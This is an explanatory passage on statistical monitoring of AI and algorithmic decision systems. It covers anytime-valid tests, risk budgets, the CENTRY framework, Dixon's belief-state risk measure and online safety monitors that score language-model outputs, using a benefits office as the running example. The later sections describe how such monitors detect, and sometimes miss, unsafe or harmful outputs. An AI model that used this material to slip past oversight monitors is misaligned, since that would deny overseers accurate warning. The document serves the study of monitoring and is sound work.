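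Hubig and colleagues set the limit by simulation. They generate many sequences at the normal error rate, record the highest score in each, and choose a limit that only the desired share of sequences exceeds. The length of the sequence matters, because the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% if a CUSUM runs for long enough. Their simulations also show how little a test can do with few cases. Among hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year, most of the simulated charts raised no alarm within the year even though care had become worse. (For one of their measures, they also adjusted the weights for how ill each patient was.)

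### Why a product that reaches 20 is evidence

A CUSUM that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of ever raising one, however often someone checks the data.

These tests can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the office's error rate is 4% rather than 2%. Each decision multiplies the gambler's money by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at a 4% error rate divided by its probability at 2%. An error doubles the money, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

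If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

The game is fair, so the gambler has $1 on average after any number of decisions. If the true rate is below 2%, the gambler loses money on average.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 5%, the average winnings would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The product therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the error rate stays at or below 2%. This is called Ville's inequality. The 5% limit holds whether the office checks once a year or after every claim, because it covers every possible moment.

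Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the product reaches 20 after about 380 labelled decisions. The office doesn't have to guess the new rate correctly, because it can split the $1 equally between bets on 3%, 4% and 6% and add up the results. If the true rate is 4%, this split requires at most about 140 more labelled decisions.

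The same reasoning explains CUSUM. Its score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, except that someone tops the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The top-ups keep the test sensitive, but they also make the game unfair, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

Betting also produces anytime-valid bounds on the error rate. The office can run a separate bet against every possible rate and discard each rate whose bet reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a range that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the monitoring. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance. If the whole range lies above the office's limit, the office has good reason to raise an alarm.

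### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas use an anytime-valid bound to track running risk. Their method, supervised risk monitoring, works in four steps:

1. Label a reference sample of cases from normal conditions and calculate an upper bound on the normal risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the rise in risk that the institution will accept.
3. As new labels arrive, recalculate an anytime-valid lower bound on running risk.
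4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of being wrong, so an office that wants to keep it to 5% or less can allow 2.5% for each bound.

The size of the reference sample affects how large a rise in errors the alarm can detect. Suppose the office labels 1,000 claims, finds 20 errors, and accepts a rise of one percentage point. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.1% on the normal error rate, so the alarm line is 4.1%. Even if the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, it would stay below the line. With 12,000 reference labels, the upper bound would be about 2.3% and the line 3.3%. The office could also use a fixed limit of 3%, which requires no reference sample.

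The bound also depends on the formula used. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple textbook formula, would put the upper bound from 1,000 labels at 6.3%. It does not account for how little losses vary when errors are rare. In Podkopaev and Ramdas' simulations, bounds that adapt to the variation in losses detected harmful changes sooner.

They also tested the method on image classifiers. They trained a network on clean pictures of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, with an alarm for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. In 50 runs for each distortion, moving the digits within the picture was consistently harmful, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them was not. To a person, moving the digits is arguably the mildest of these changes, so someone who looked only at the inputs could easily have worried about the wrong distortion. In a second test,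 a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the alarm was for a rise of five percentage points in how often the set missed the correct label. Of the three levels of fog they added, only the thickest consistently raised the miss rate enough for an alarm.

### Adding AI-made labels

Human labels are expensive, and the office has many more claims than audits. Zhang and colleagues extend supervised monitoring to use both. In their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, a second AI model supplies a synthetic label for each unaudited case, and the human labels correct its bias. The estimated risk is

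(average loss by AI labels on unaudited cases) + (average loss by human labels on audited cases) − (average loss by AI labels on audited cases)

Suppose an AI reviewer marks 5.5% of the office's unaudited claims as wrong. On the audited claims, it marks 5% as wrong, while human auditors find errors in only 2%. The reviewer therefore overstates the error rate by three percentage points, and subtracting these from 5.5% gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%. This correction works even if the reviewer is inaccurate, as long as the audited claims are representative of the rest.

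Zhang and colleagues also multiply the two AI terms by a weight, which they choose from past data. With a weight of zero, the AI labels have no effect. The alarm still goes off when a lower bound on running risk exceeds the upper bound on normal risk plus the tolerance.

At each step of the experiments, one human label and 15 unlabelled cases arrived. The first experiment gradually added noise to images, and the running risk passed its limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and supervised monitoring did so at about step 800. A method that uses no labels after deployment, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, raised no alarm in the period tested.

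In the second experiment, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder from step 200. The running risk passed its limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with AI labels and step 530 without them. When a stronger model, GPT-4.1, supplied the labels and the weight was adaptive, the alarm came earlier, at step 450 on average.

These savings are modest. In the image experiment, about 11,400 AI labels brought the alarm forward by 40 steps, which saved 40 human labels. The researchers allowed a total false alarm rate of 25%. An institution that wanted a rate of 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm with either method.

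AI labels can slow detection because they widen the possible range of each estimate, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that monitoring improves only if the labels track the true losses closely enough to make up for this.

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) measured how much AI labels can add to human labels in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, which describes the open-source library GLIDE. When AI and human labels had a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels plus 1,000 AI labels were worth about 1,100 human labels. At a correlation of 0.1, there was almost no gain. They also tested an AI judge on 568 conversations that experts had marked as safe or risky. The judge rated about 65.5% as risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. Intervals based only on the AI judge usually missed the true value, while the corrected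 intervals contained it about as often as they should have.

A high correlation is hard to get when errors are rare. If an AI reviewer catches 80% of the office's errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions, the correlation is about 0.70, and the office's 50 monthly audits give as much information as about 93 would without the reviewer. If it wrongly flags 5%, the correlation falls to 0.43 and the equivalent number of audits falls to about 60. GLIDE's monitors also need enough human labels in each batch for the estimate to approximately follow a bell curve. Fifty audits with one expected error are too few, so the office would have to combine several months of audits into each batch.

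### Dilution and restarted monitors

The main weakness of running risk, as described earlier, is that a long good record dilutes a new problem, so the monitor reacts more slowly the longer a system has worked well. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4% after 10,000 decisions, it takes another 10,000 decisions, or ten months, to lift the average to 3%. A monitor with a limit of 3% would take longer still to raise an alarm, since its lower bound is below the average. The language-model experiment hardly tested this, because the questions became harder after only 200 steps.

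Zhang and colleagues say they aim to detect lasting declines, not momentary ones. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to retrain an expensive model, but ten months at double the error rate is also a lasting decline.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the expected loss at each decision instead of the average. After each label, they multiply the gambler's money by

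1 + λ × (loss − limit)

where λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier results. They raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the allowed false alarm rate, so the threshold is 20 for a rate of 5%.

This method avoids averaging, but the delay still depends heavily on how strict the limit is. With a limit of 3% and the best fixed stake, the product takes about 1,900 labelled decisions to detect an error rate of 4%, five times as many as with a limit of 2%. The gambler can also lose most of the money during years when the error rate is low. With the earlier bet on 4% against 2%, 10,000 decisions at a 2% error rate would leave almost nothing, and the gambler would then need about 8,000 decisions at 4% to get back to $1.

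Restarting the monitor solves both problems. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a simple version, in which a new test begins at every step and the first one to reach its threshold triggers the alarm. If the office starts a new test each month, January's good results can't mask a rise in April, because the test that began in April doesn't include them. That test would need about 380 labelled decisions to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

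Restarting the test weakens the guarantee because each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises with every restart. With monthly restarts and a threshold of 20, the office can instead rely on false alarms coming at least 20 months apart on average. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to cases where nobody knows the exact distribution of losses before or after the change. CUSUM belongs to the same family of methods (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

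*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another restart method to deployed models and finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when risk rises more. An office can therefore use a restarted monitor to catch sudden failures and keep the running average to report on its whole record.

### Level and slope in 1.3 million mortgages

Even a well-designed alarm doesn't show what has changed. Xu's study of American mortgages separates two kinds of change that an ordinary dashboard combines.

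When interest rates fall, many homeowners refinance and pay off their old mortgage early. Lenders use models to estimate each borrower's chance of doing so. A wave of refinancing may make those estimates too low for everyone, even if the model is still right about which borrowers are more likely to repay early. Xu describes the two parts with an equation:

actual log-odds = α + β × (log-odds predicted by the model)

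The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The level, α, raises or lowers the odds for every loan by the same factor. The slope, β, measures how strongly differences in the model's scores are associated with differences in outcomes.

Xu removes the level by taking the number of early repayments in a month as given and testing only which loans were repaid. Suppose the model gives loan A four times loan B's odds of early repayment, and exactly one of them is repaid early. The chance that it was A is 80% with a slope of 1, 67% with a slope of 0.5, and 50% with a slope of 0. The level doesn't affect these chances because it multiplies both loans' odds by the same amount.

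Xu used data on 1.3 million loans made between 1999 and 2024 from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. Each month, Xu monitored 20,000 of these loans. Xu retrained one model, called "maintained", every January on the previous ten years of data, and froze others in 2003, 2006, 2009, 2012 or 2015. Xu also included a simpler statistical model for comparison. Xu developed the method on data from 2004 to 2015 and kept 2016 to August 2025 for a later test.

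The study has three monitors:

- The slope product multiplies monthly likelihood ratios to test whether the slope has fallen below 0.646. It signals at 20 and has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.
- The level sum restarts every month and signals when there is strong evidence that the odds are more than about 10% above or below the model's prediction.
- The restart-intersection rule calculates a range of plausible slopes from each starting month onwards. It signals when no single slope lies in all the ranges, which means that the slope has probably changed. False alarms come at least 20 months apart on average.

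| Model | Start | Slope product | Level sum | Restart-intersection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained | January 2004 | No alarm | January 2004 | January 2005, up |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | No alarm | January 2004 | March 2005, down |
| Simpler model | January 2004 | May 2007 | January 2004 | March 2006, down |
| Frozen in 2006 | January 2007 | No alarm | October 2007 | None reported |
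| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | No alarm | January 2010 | August 2011, down |
| Frozen in 2012 | January 2013 | No alarm | November 2013 | None reported |
| Maintained, later test | January 2016 | No alarm | January 2018 | August 2019, up |
| Frozen in 2015, later test | January 2016 | No alarm | January 2018 | April 2018, down |

The level moved outside its tolerance for every model, sometimes in the first month. A lender can correct this by adjusting all the predictions together. The slope product signalled for only one model, so there was little evidence that the slopes had fallen below the limit. The restart-intersection rule also signals for smaller changes and for improvements. It first signalled for the maintained model in the month that model was first retrained after monitoring began. That alarm may well reflect a real change, but it is no reason to withdraw the model.

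Xu then examined a common dashboard statistic, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a loan that is repaid early than to one that isn't. Xu kept each month's loans and number of early repayments, held the slope fixed, and drew at random which loans were repaid early. These simulations reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in the maintained model's AUC in the development period and 70% in the later test. The 95% intervals are wide, at 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%.

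An ordinary dashboard statistic can therefore move substantially without any change in the model's association with outcomes, and alarms based on such statistics can be almost useless. In another of Xu's simulations, an AUC chart with thresholds common in the industry raised an alarm in at least 99.75% of runs in which the slope never changed. The benefits office should be careful with a monthly AUC for a model that predicts which claimants will miss a deadline, because a fall might mean only that this month's claimants were harder to tell apart.

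A change in level can do harm even when the slope is stable. A lender that expects 1.5% of loans to be repaid early and sees 3% may lose money, however well the model ranks the loans. Slopes can also differ between groups in ways the overall slope doesn't show. The maintained model's slope was 0.83 for loans made in 2006 and 2007 and 1.07 for loans made from 1999 to 2001.

In simulations of a large fall in the slope, a restarted version of the slope test took a median of 45 months to detect it, so the study doesn't show that the new monitors are fast. A CUSUM of the scores took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed. Xu registered the hypotheses before downloading the loan data, and several failed. One was that the restarted slope test would signal for a frozen model but not for the maintained one. This held in the development period but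 failed in the later test. Xu chose the slope product as the main test only after seeing the results.

The direction of an alarm can also mislead. In August 2019 the restart-intersection rule signalled a rise for the maintained model, but the average slope was 0.927 from that month onwards, compared with 0.954 before it. The rule compares the ranges from two starting months, so its result can differ from the longer trend.

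### What the tests assume and what they miss

The bounds in supervised and prediction-powered monitoring need a loss with a known maximum, so the largest possible loss sets the scale for all the others. If an office scored an ordinary error as $500 and a grave failure as $200,000, an ordinary error would count as only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a doubling of ordinary errors would barely change the running risk. The office would do better to run one monitor for errors of any kind and another for grave failures.

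The labels must be representative of the decisions. According to MAPIE, an open-source library that includes supervised risk monitoring, the method needs at least some labels from the period it monitors. If those labels come only from appeals, the test measures the error rate among people who appeal. A 5% false alarm guarantee doesn't protect against this sampling bias because it covers only chance.

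Labels can also become less representative over time. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital warning system that makes doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients. Doctors' use of the system depended on their earlier experience with it. As they come to trust it, they may act on more of its warnings, which would make more of its correct warnings look wrong.

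Supervised monitoring also requires the outcomes of decisions. It can process late labels in batches, but the wait adds to the detection delay. If the office learns whether a decision was right only after three months, even a perfect test would raise its alarm three months late. For outcomes that never arrive, the office needs random audits or another remedy for missing labels.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks do. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee covers one monitored setting over time, not several settings at once. If the office monitored 20 groups of claimants separately, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64% if the groups were independent. The office could divide the 5% among the groups, but each monitor would then take longer to detect a real rise. A single monitor for all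 claimants could miss a rise in one group, since errors could rise for women and fall for men without changing the total.

No test detects harm that its loss function leaves out. If the office counts only wrong awards and refusals, the monitor will not detect correct payments that arrive six weeks late or a letter that reveals someone's illness to a neighbour. Most of the gender gap in the London care summaries came from omissions, which a monitor that counted only false statements would have missed.

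The tests also ignore most links between decisions, such as repeated errors about the same person. The definition of a loss can include some of these links. For example, the office could run a second monitor that counts a wrong decision as a loss only if the same person had another wrong decision in the past year. The office would need linked records for each person, and it would have to suspect already that repeated errors are a problem.

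Rare harms take a long time to detect, even with perfect labels. Suppose the chance of a grave failure doubles from one in 10,000 decisions to one in 5,000. A test that multiplies likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 would need about 78,000 decisions to detect the change. At 1,000 decisions a month, that is six and a half years, and the office should expect to have had about 15 grave failures by then.

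## Risk budgets and estimates of hidden risk

A risk budget limits the total risk or harm allowed over a period, and each decision counts against it. Suppose the benefits office may make at most 300 wrong decisions in a calendar year. At 20 a month it makes 240, which leaves 60 to spare. Unlike a test for change, which checks whether the error rate has risen, a budget limits the total even when the rate has not risen.

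If the error rate doubles at the start of July, the office will already have made 120 errors and will make 40 a month from then on, so the budget will run out in mid-November. A test that multiplies likelihood ratios needs about 380 labelled decisions to detect this rise, so it would signal in July if the office labels every claim.

A budget can also run out when nothing has changed. An office that got 2.6% of claims wrong from the start would make 26 errors a month and pass its limit in mid-December, but a comparison with its own past would show no change. The same would happen at an error rate of 2% if the office received 1,300 claims a month instead of 1,000. If it received 1,000 claims a month and its error rate doubled from 2% to 4% in November, it would finish the year with 280 errors and stay within its budget despite a serious fault. The office therefore needs both a budget and a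 test for changes in the error rate.

If errors are independent, a margin of 60 is generous, because the standard deviation of the yearly total is only about 15. Errors with a common cause can use up that margin quickly. In the earlier example of the broken payroll feed, a year with one bad month (156 errors) and 11 normal ones (about 13 each) would total about 299 errors.

All of this assumes that the office knows about every error. The random audit described earlier could only place the yearly total between about 110 and 370, so the office couldn't tell whether it had kept to 300. To be 95% confident that it had, it would have to find no more than eight errors in its 600 audits. An office with a true error rate of 2% would find so few in only about 15% of years.

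### Dividing a budget and adding up its use

An office can divide its risk budget among teams, months or the steps of a decision. A limit of 300 errors in 12,000 decisions is an error rate of 2.5%. If the system makes each decision in five steps, the office can allow each step an error rate of 0.5%. The overall rate then can't exceed 2.5%, the sum of the steps' rates, however errors in different steps are related.

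Computer scientists have worked out in detail how limits of this kind add up in differential privacy, a way to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. The data keeper adds random noise to each published figure, and the privacy loss, written ε, measures how much one person's record can affect the result. For any two sets of data that differ in one person's record, and any range of results,

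P(result in the range, from one set) ≤ e^ε × P(result in the range, from the other set)

If ε is 0.1, a person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. If the keeper publishes a second figure with the same ε and fresh noise, the two factors multiply to e^0.2, so the values of ε add up to 0.2. A keeper with a budget of 1 can therefore publish ten such figures, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier ones. Simple addition often overstates the total loss. For 100 figures it gives 10, but a more refined theorem gives about 5.9 if the keeper accepts a chance of about one in 100,000 that the limit fails.

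Privacy losses don't accumulate when the figures concern different people. If ten figures each cover a separate district, and nobody lives in two, each person's loss is still 0.1. A privacy budget therefore protects each individual, whereas the office's 300 errors could all fall on a few families. The office could also protect individuals by keeping a second budget for each claimant.

A risk budget differs from a privacy budget in three ways. The office has to estimate its error rate from labels, whereas a data keeper chooses the noise and can prove the privacy loss in advance. Privacy losses add up according to a proven rule, but a family's third missed payment may do more harm than the first two together. An appeal can also undo part of the harm of a wrong decision, while nobody can take back a published figure.

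The most practical difference is that when the budget runs out, a data keeper can refuse the next question, but the office has to keep deciding claims. Suppose caseworkers get 3% of claims wrong without the AI. If the budget runs out because the AI-assisted error rate has doubled to 4% on 1,000 claims a month, switching the AI off prevents ten errors a month. If it runs out because claims rose to 1,300 a month while the error rate stayed at 2%, switching the AI off adds 13 errors a month.

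### CENTRY

An office that waits for outcome labels learns about its errors late. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes estimating risk from an AI system's behaviour as it runs and adjusting the system when the estimate is too high.

They define risk as expected harm, like the office's expected loss, and divide it into three parts:

total risk ≈ data risk + hardware risk + model risk

Each part has its own budget. Suppose the office expects to lose $10,000 a month: $6,000 from bad data against a budget of $5,000, $1,000 from hardware against a budget of $2,000, and $3,000 from the model against a budget of $5,000. The total is within the combined limit of $12,000, but data risk is over its own limit. Banerjee and Raju treat the split as bookkeeping and do not claim that the three parts have independent causes.

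The risk budgets in CENTRY cap the level of risk at each moment, and decisions do not gradually use them up. An office could stay just under its caps for ten years and comply throughout, however many people it harmed in that time. An institution that wants to limit cumulative harm would need to keep a separate running total.

The monitor sees only what goes into the AI system and what comes out. It keeps a probability distribution over one fast-changing hidden state, which describes the current interaction, and three slow ones, which describe data, hardware and model risk. At each step, it does the following:

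1. It predicts the next interaction.
2. It calculates the surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to what actually happened.
3. It updates its beliefs about the hidden states and converts each slow one into a rating between 0 and 1.
4. It compares the ratings with their limits and chooses an intervention if one is too high, such as blocking a data source, reducing computing power or requiring human approval.
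5. It adjusts its own model and its rule for choosing interventions.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the data or the model caused a problem. The monitor has to learn this from past cases that have evidence about the cause, from sources such as controlled experiments, incident investigations and audits.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate the method with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it replies, "No special review or monitoring is needed." The monitor had assigned a probability of 96% to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident answer without sources. The surprise is therefore −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation.

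The monitor then rates data risk at 0.977, against a limit of 0.3. Hardware and model risk, at 0.011 and 0.036, are well below their limits of 0.2. The monitor responds by blocking an unreliable source and requiring two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It forecasts that the data risk rating will drop to 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers, and some are odd. The predicted chance of another confident answer without sources is 4% before the intervention and 3.9% after it. The 4% dates from before the monitor detected a possible problem with the data, but the example still doesn't show that the intervention would change the assistant's answers much. The rating of 0.977 is the probability that a hidden number is above zero, not an amount of harm, and someone has to decide how it relates to harm to patients.

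Surprise is an unreliable sign of harm, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. A measure of surprise, like a drift detector, could have missed Robodebt's faulty formula because the formula was there from the start. The monitor also rates risk at every step, even when surprise is low, but it can detect a familiar fault only if its training included evidence that the fault was harmful.

### What CENTRY's theorems assume

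The theorem most relevant to budgets bounds the chance that any of the three risks breaks its ceiling in the next T steps. It divides an allowed failure probability, δ, among the risks and steps, for example into equal shares of δ/(3T). If each risk's chance of breaking its ceiling at each step is no more than its share, the chance of any violation is at most δ. For 12 monthly steps and a δ of 5%, each equal share is about 0.14%.

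The theorem requires the monitor to estimate these small probabilities to within a known margin. The office would find it hard to confirm that accuracy from experience. It would need about 2,160 independent checks without a violation to be 95% confident that the true probability was below 0.14%. With three components each checked monthly, this would take 60 years.

Another theorem gives how often interventions must work to reduce total risk on average. Suppose an effective intervention lowers the office's expected loss by $6,000 a month, and an ineffective one lets it rise by up to $2,000. Interventions then have to work at least 2,000 / (2,000 + 6,000), or 25%, of the time. The office would have to run experiments to find out how often its interventions work.

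CENTRY also has to identify the right component. In an idealised case, each component leaves a separate trace in the system's behaviour, and the trace is as large as the random noise in one observation. About 40 independent observations are then enough to choose between two suspected components with 95% confidence. If bad data and a bad model produce the same wrong answers, more observations will not show which is at fault.

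The theorem on detection delay covers a lasting shift in one hidden risk and assumes that the monitor has the correct value of the new drift from the moment the shift begins. An office therefore can't use it to estimate how quickly CENTRY would detect a fault that nobody had anticipated.

Banerjee and Raju say that their guarantees are conditional, and that they have not tested the framework on large-scale AI systems or benchmark data. CENTRY therefore has no field evidence. They suggest damaging one component on purpose to see whether only its rating rises. The benefits office could do this using test claims with a corrupted payroll field. It would also need to add a fourth component for its caseworkers, because the three-part split includes human oversight only indirectly.

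### Dixon's belief states

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or trading shares, as well as giving answers. In *Belief at Risk*, Dixon (2026) estimates the risk of an agent that can't directly observe its situation. A trading agent, for instance, doesn't know whether the market is calm or entering a crisis.

Dixon asks a language model to read the evidence and give a probability for each possible situation. A filter then combines these probabilities with what it expected from the previous step:

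new belief in a situation ∝ (language model's probability)^η × (expected probability)

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the language model's estimate gets. Suppose the benefits office puts the chance that its payroll feed is broken at 5%, and the language model's estimate, based on the latest complaints, is 70%. The office's new estimate is about 11% if η is 1 and about 7% if η is 0.5, and it stays at 5% if η is 0. It therefore takes repeated high estimates from the model to overturn the office's earlier view.

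Dixon's measure of model risk, Belief-at-Risk, is

uncertainty × (1 + drift) × tail loss

Uncertainty is highest when all situations seem equally likely to the agent and zero when it is sure of one. Drift measures how far the agent's belief has moved since the previous step. In Dixon's case study, the tail loss is the average loss on the worst 5% of days in a 60-day window.

The case study uses daily American share prices from 2021 to 2025 and four market situations: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. The filter gave "neutral" the highest probability on 84% of days. Belief-at-Risk was highest between March and June 2025, a period that included great uncertainty over US tariffs. These results are plausible, but they don't show that the measure gives warning of an agent's mistakes. Dixon derived the labels for the true situation from market movements and does not treat them as ground truth.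 The language model may also have learned in training what happened in those months.

A more basic weakness of the formula is that it can give a low score to an agent that is confident but wrong. Dixon points out that such an agent can be very risky, but if the agent is completely certain, its uncertainty is zero and so is Belief-at-Risk. If there are two possible situations, the tail loss is fixed and there is no drift, an agent that is 99% sure of the wrong situation scores about a twelfth of what an agent that considers both equally likely scores. An institution should therefore also compare the agent's stated probabilities with what later happened, as Dixon recommends.

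The list of possible situations can itself be wrong. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Dixon reports that a "crisis" category kept a high probability although market outcomes were fairly benign. The category may have absorbed several kinds of uncertainty that had no label. At the benefits office, a monitor with only the categories "normal" and "broken feed" might similarly attribute a problem to the feed when the actual cause was that caseworkers had stopped checking. Better calibration can't fix a missing category, so Dixon recommends validating an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and goals separately.

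Dixon also estimates the risk that remains after an institution adds controls. If human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 in one year to 20 in the next, the control is 80% effective and 20% of the risk remains. This calculation leaves out exposure, which here is the total number of actions the agent took. If the agent took half as many actions in the second year, the rate of unauthorised actions fell by only 60%.

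### Alarms while an agent works

A simpler approach is to monitor a single task and stop it when it starts to go wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score the safety of a language model's output after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The output can then be stopped, given a stronger check or referred to a person.

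They set the threshold with labelled examples. In one version, if n safe sequences are available and a threshold would wrongly flag k of them, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the allowed false alarm rate

With 99 safe sequences and an allowed false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average, provided new cases resemble the examples. A stricter version makes it likely that the particular threshold chosen stays within 5%, but it usually needs more examples. Institutions can also limit missed detections, though this causes more false alarms.

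Schirmer and colleagues tested the rule on mathematical problems and on conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. It flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complex method that accumulates evidence with an anytime-valid test, though that method sometimes caught more of them. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the safety score. With a scorer trained for the task, the rule caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, but with a general-purpose scorer it caught fewer than 80% in another. On the mathematical problems, using the language model's own confidence instead of a separate scorer cut detection from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

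*CURA* (2026) applies alarms to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It separates thresholds that have a statistical guarantee from thresholds tuned on past runs, which have none. Adding a measure of how surprising the next screen was improved detection slightly, which modestly supports using surprise in monitoring. Combining all 14 signals worked less well than using a selection of them.

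These alarms apply to one task at a time, so false alarms can still add up across many tasks. Suppose an agent handles the office's 1,000 monthly claims and gets 20 wrong. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the monitor would raise 49 false alarms and 16 correct ones. It also does not take earlier claims into account, so a person whose claims score just above the threshold every month would never trigger an alarm.

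| Approach | What it observes | What it estimates | What it triggers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Raju | Inputs and outputs of a running system | Hidden data, hardware and model risk | Changes to those components | Nothing yet; invented example |
| Dixon | Evidence that a language model interprets | Probabilities of hidden situations, combined with tail losses | Changed investments in the case study; escalation if the institution sets a threshold | Share prices |
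| Schirmer and colleagues | A safety score after each step | Whether the current output is unsafe | An alarm during the task | Mathematical problems and harmful conversations |

The threshold alarm has the strongest evidence behind it and is the easiest for the benefits office to adopt, but none of the three approaches measures how much harm the office has done so far. The office would still need random audits and outcome labels to know how much of its risk budget it had used.

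### Objections to budgeting harm

A limit of 300 errors can look like permission to make 300 errors. If the office has made only 200 by December and then discovers a fault that causes ten more a month, a manager who looks only at the budget has no reason to hurry. The office can avoid this by requiring staff to fix any fault when the repair costs less than the harm it prevents. At $500 an error, this fault does $5,000 of harm a month, so a $1,000 repair is worthwhile however much of the budget is left. A budget of zero would be no better, because no office that makes 12,000 decisions a year could meet it, and staff would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

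A deeper objection is that it may not make sense to add together harms to different people. At $500 each, 300 ordinary errors come to $150,000, which is less than the $200,000 assigned earlier to a family losing its home. But no single person loses $150,000, a point philosophers call the separateness of persons. An office can still use the total to decide how many reviewers or appeals staff it needs, but it should not use it to justify a policy that spares many people a small loss by ruining a few.

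A limit on errors per person helps here, but it can't be absolute. If the office reviewed the same 1,000 people every month and errors were independent, about 23 of them would get at least two wrong decisions in a year by chance. The office should therefore examine a person's whole record after a second error, even if it is well within its overall budget.

Weighting errors by severity requires value judgements. Suppose an update prevents 60 wrongful awards a year but causes 25 more wrongful refusals. It is an improvement if the two kinds of error count equally, but not if a wrongful refusal counts three times as much. The office can't avoid this choice by leaving out weights, because a simple count gives every error the same weight. It can publish the weight at which the answer changes, which here is 2.4. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or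 below 2.4.

Dixon suggests weighting categories of risk by their share of past losses. This is practical for a trading firm, whose losses appear in its accounts. At a benefits office, the same method could give too little weight to wrongful refusals, since a refusal that is never appealed may cost the office nothing.

A unit can also exploit the date its budget resets. It could hold difficult claims until January, or use up the rest of its budget in December by rushing through a backlog. With a calendar-year limit, the office could make 300 errors in late December and another 300 in early January without breaking the rule. A rolling limit on the past 12 months prevents this. It can also reveal a rise in errors sooner. If the error rate doubles in July after a normal year, the rolling total reaches 300 at the end of September, six weeks before the calendar-year budget runs out.

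The office should count each error in the month of the decision, not the month the error was discovered. Otherwise a unit could move errors into the next period by delaying its audits. An independent auditor should choose the sample and count the errors, because a unit that labels its own errors can meet any budget by checking less carefully.

### Who should set the limit

A statistician can work out how a limit of 300 would affect claimants, but can't determine whether 300 is acceptable. The supplier and the managers who run the system shouldn't decide alone either, because a loose limit makes their work easier while other people bear the harm.

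For a public benefits office, the best candidate to set the risk limit is a legislature, or a minister who answers to it, after hearing from claimants and the staff who handle appeals. For a private bank, a regulator could set an outer limit, as it does with capital requirements, and the board could choose a stricter one. In both cases, the public should be able to see the limit, the weights behind it and how much of it the institution has used.

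Democratic approval of a risk budget is not enough by itself to protect claimants. Parliament's design of the system and later political choices both contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Claimants therefore need rights that no budget can override, including the right to appeal and the right not to suffer discrimination. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, it owes the claimant the money regardless of how many mistakes it has already made that year.

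## Comparison with aviation

Aviation has worked with published limits on risk for decades. Where airliners cruise only 1,000 feet above one another, the limit is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and monitoring agencies estimate each year whether traffic has stayed within it. They can't do this by counting collisions, because a region may go decades without one. The benefits office has the same difficulty with its grave failures, such as a family losing its home, because they are too rare for counts to measure the risk and the office shouldn't wait for more such serious harm before acting.

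### Accident rates and the rule of three

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines and the countries that supervise them. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports 85 accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 95 accidents in 2024. That drop could easily be chance, since the difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about 13 even if safety hasn't changed. The rise from 66 accidents in 2023 to 95 in 2024 is harder to explain by chance (ICAO, 2025).

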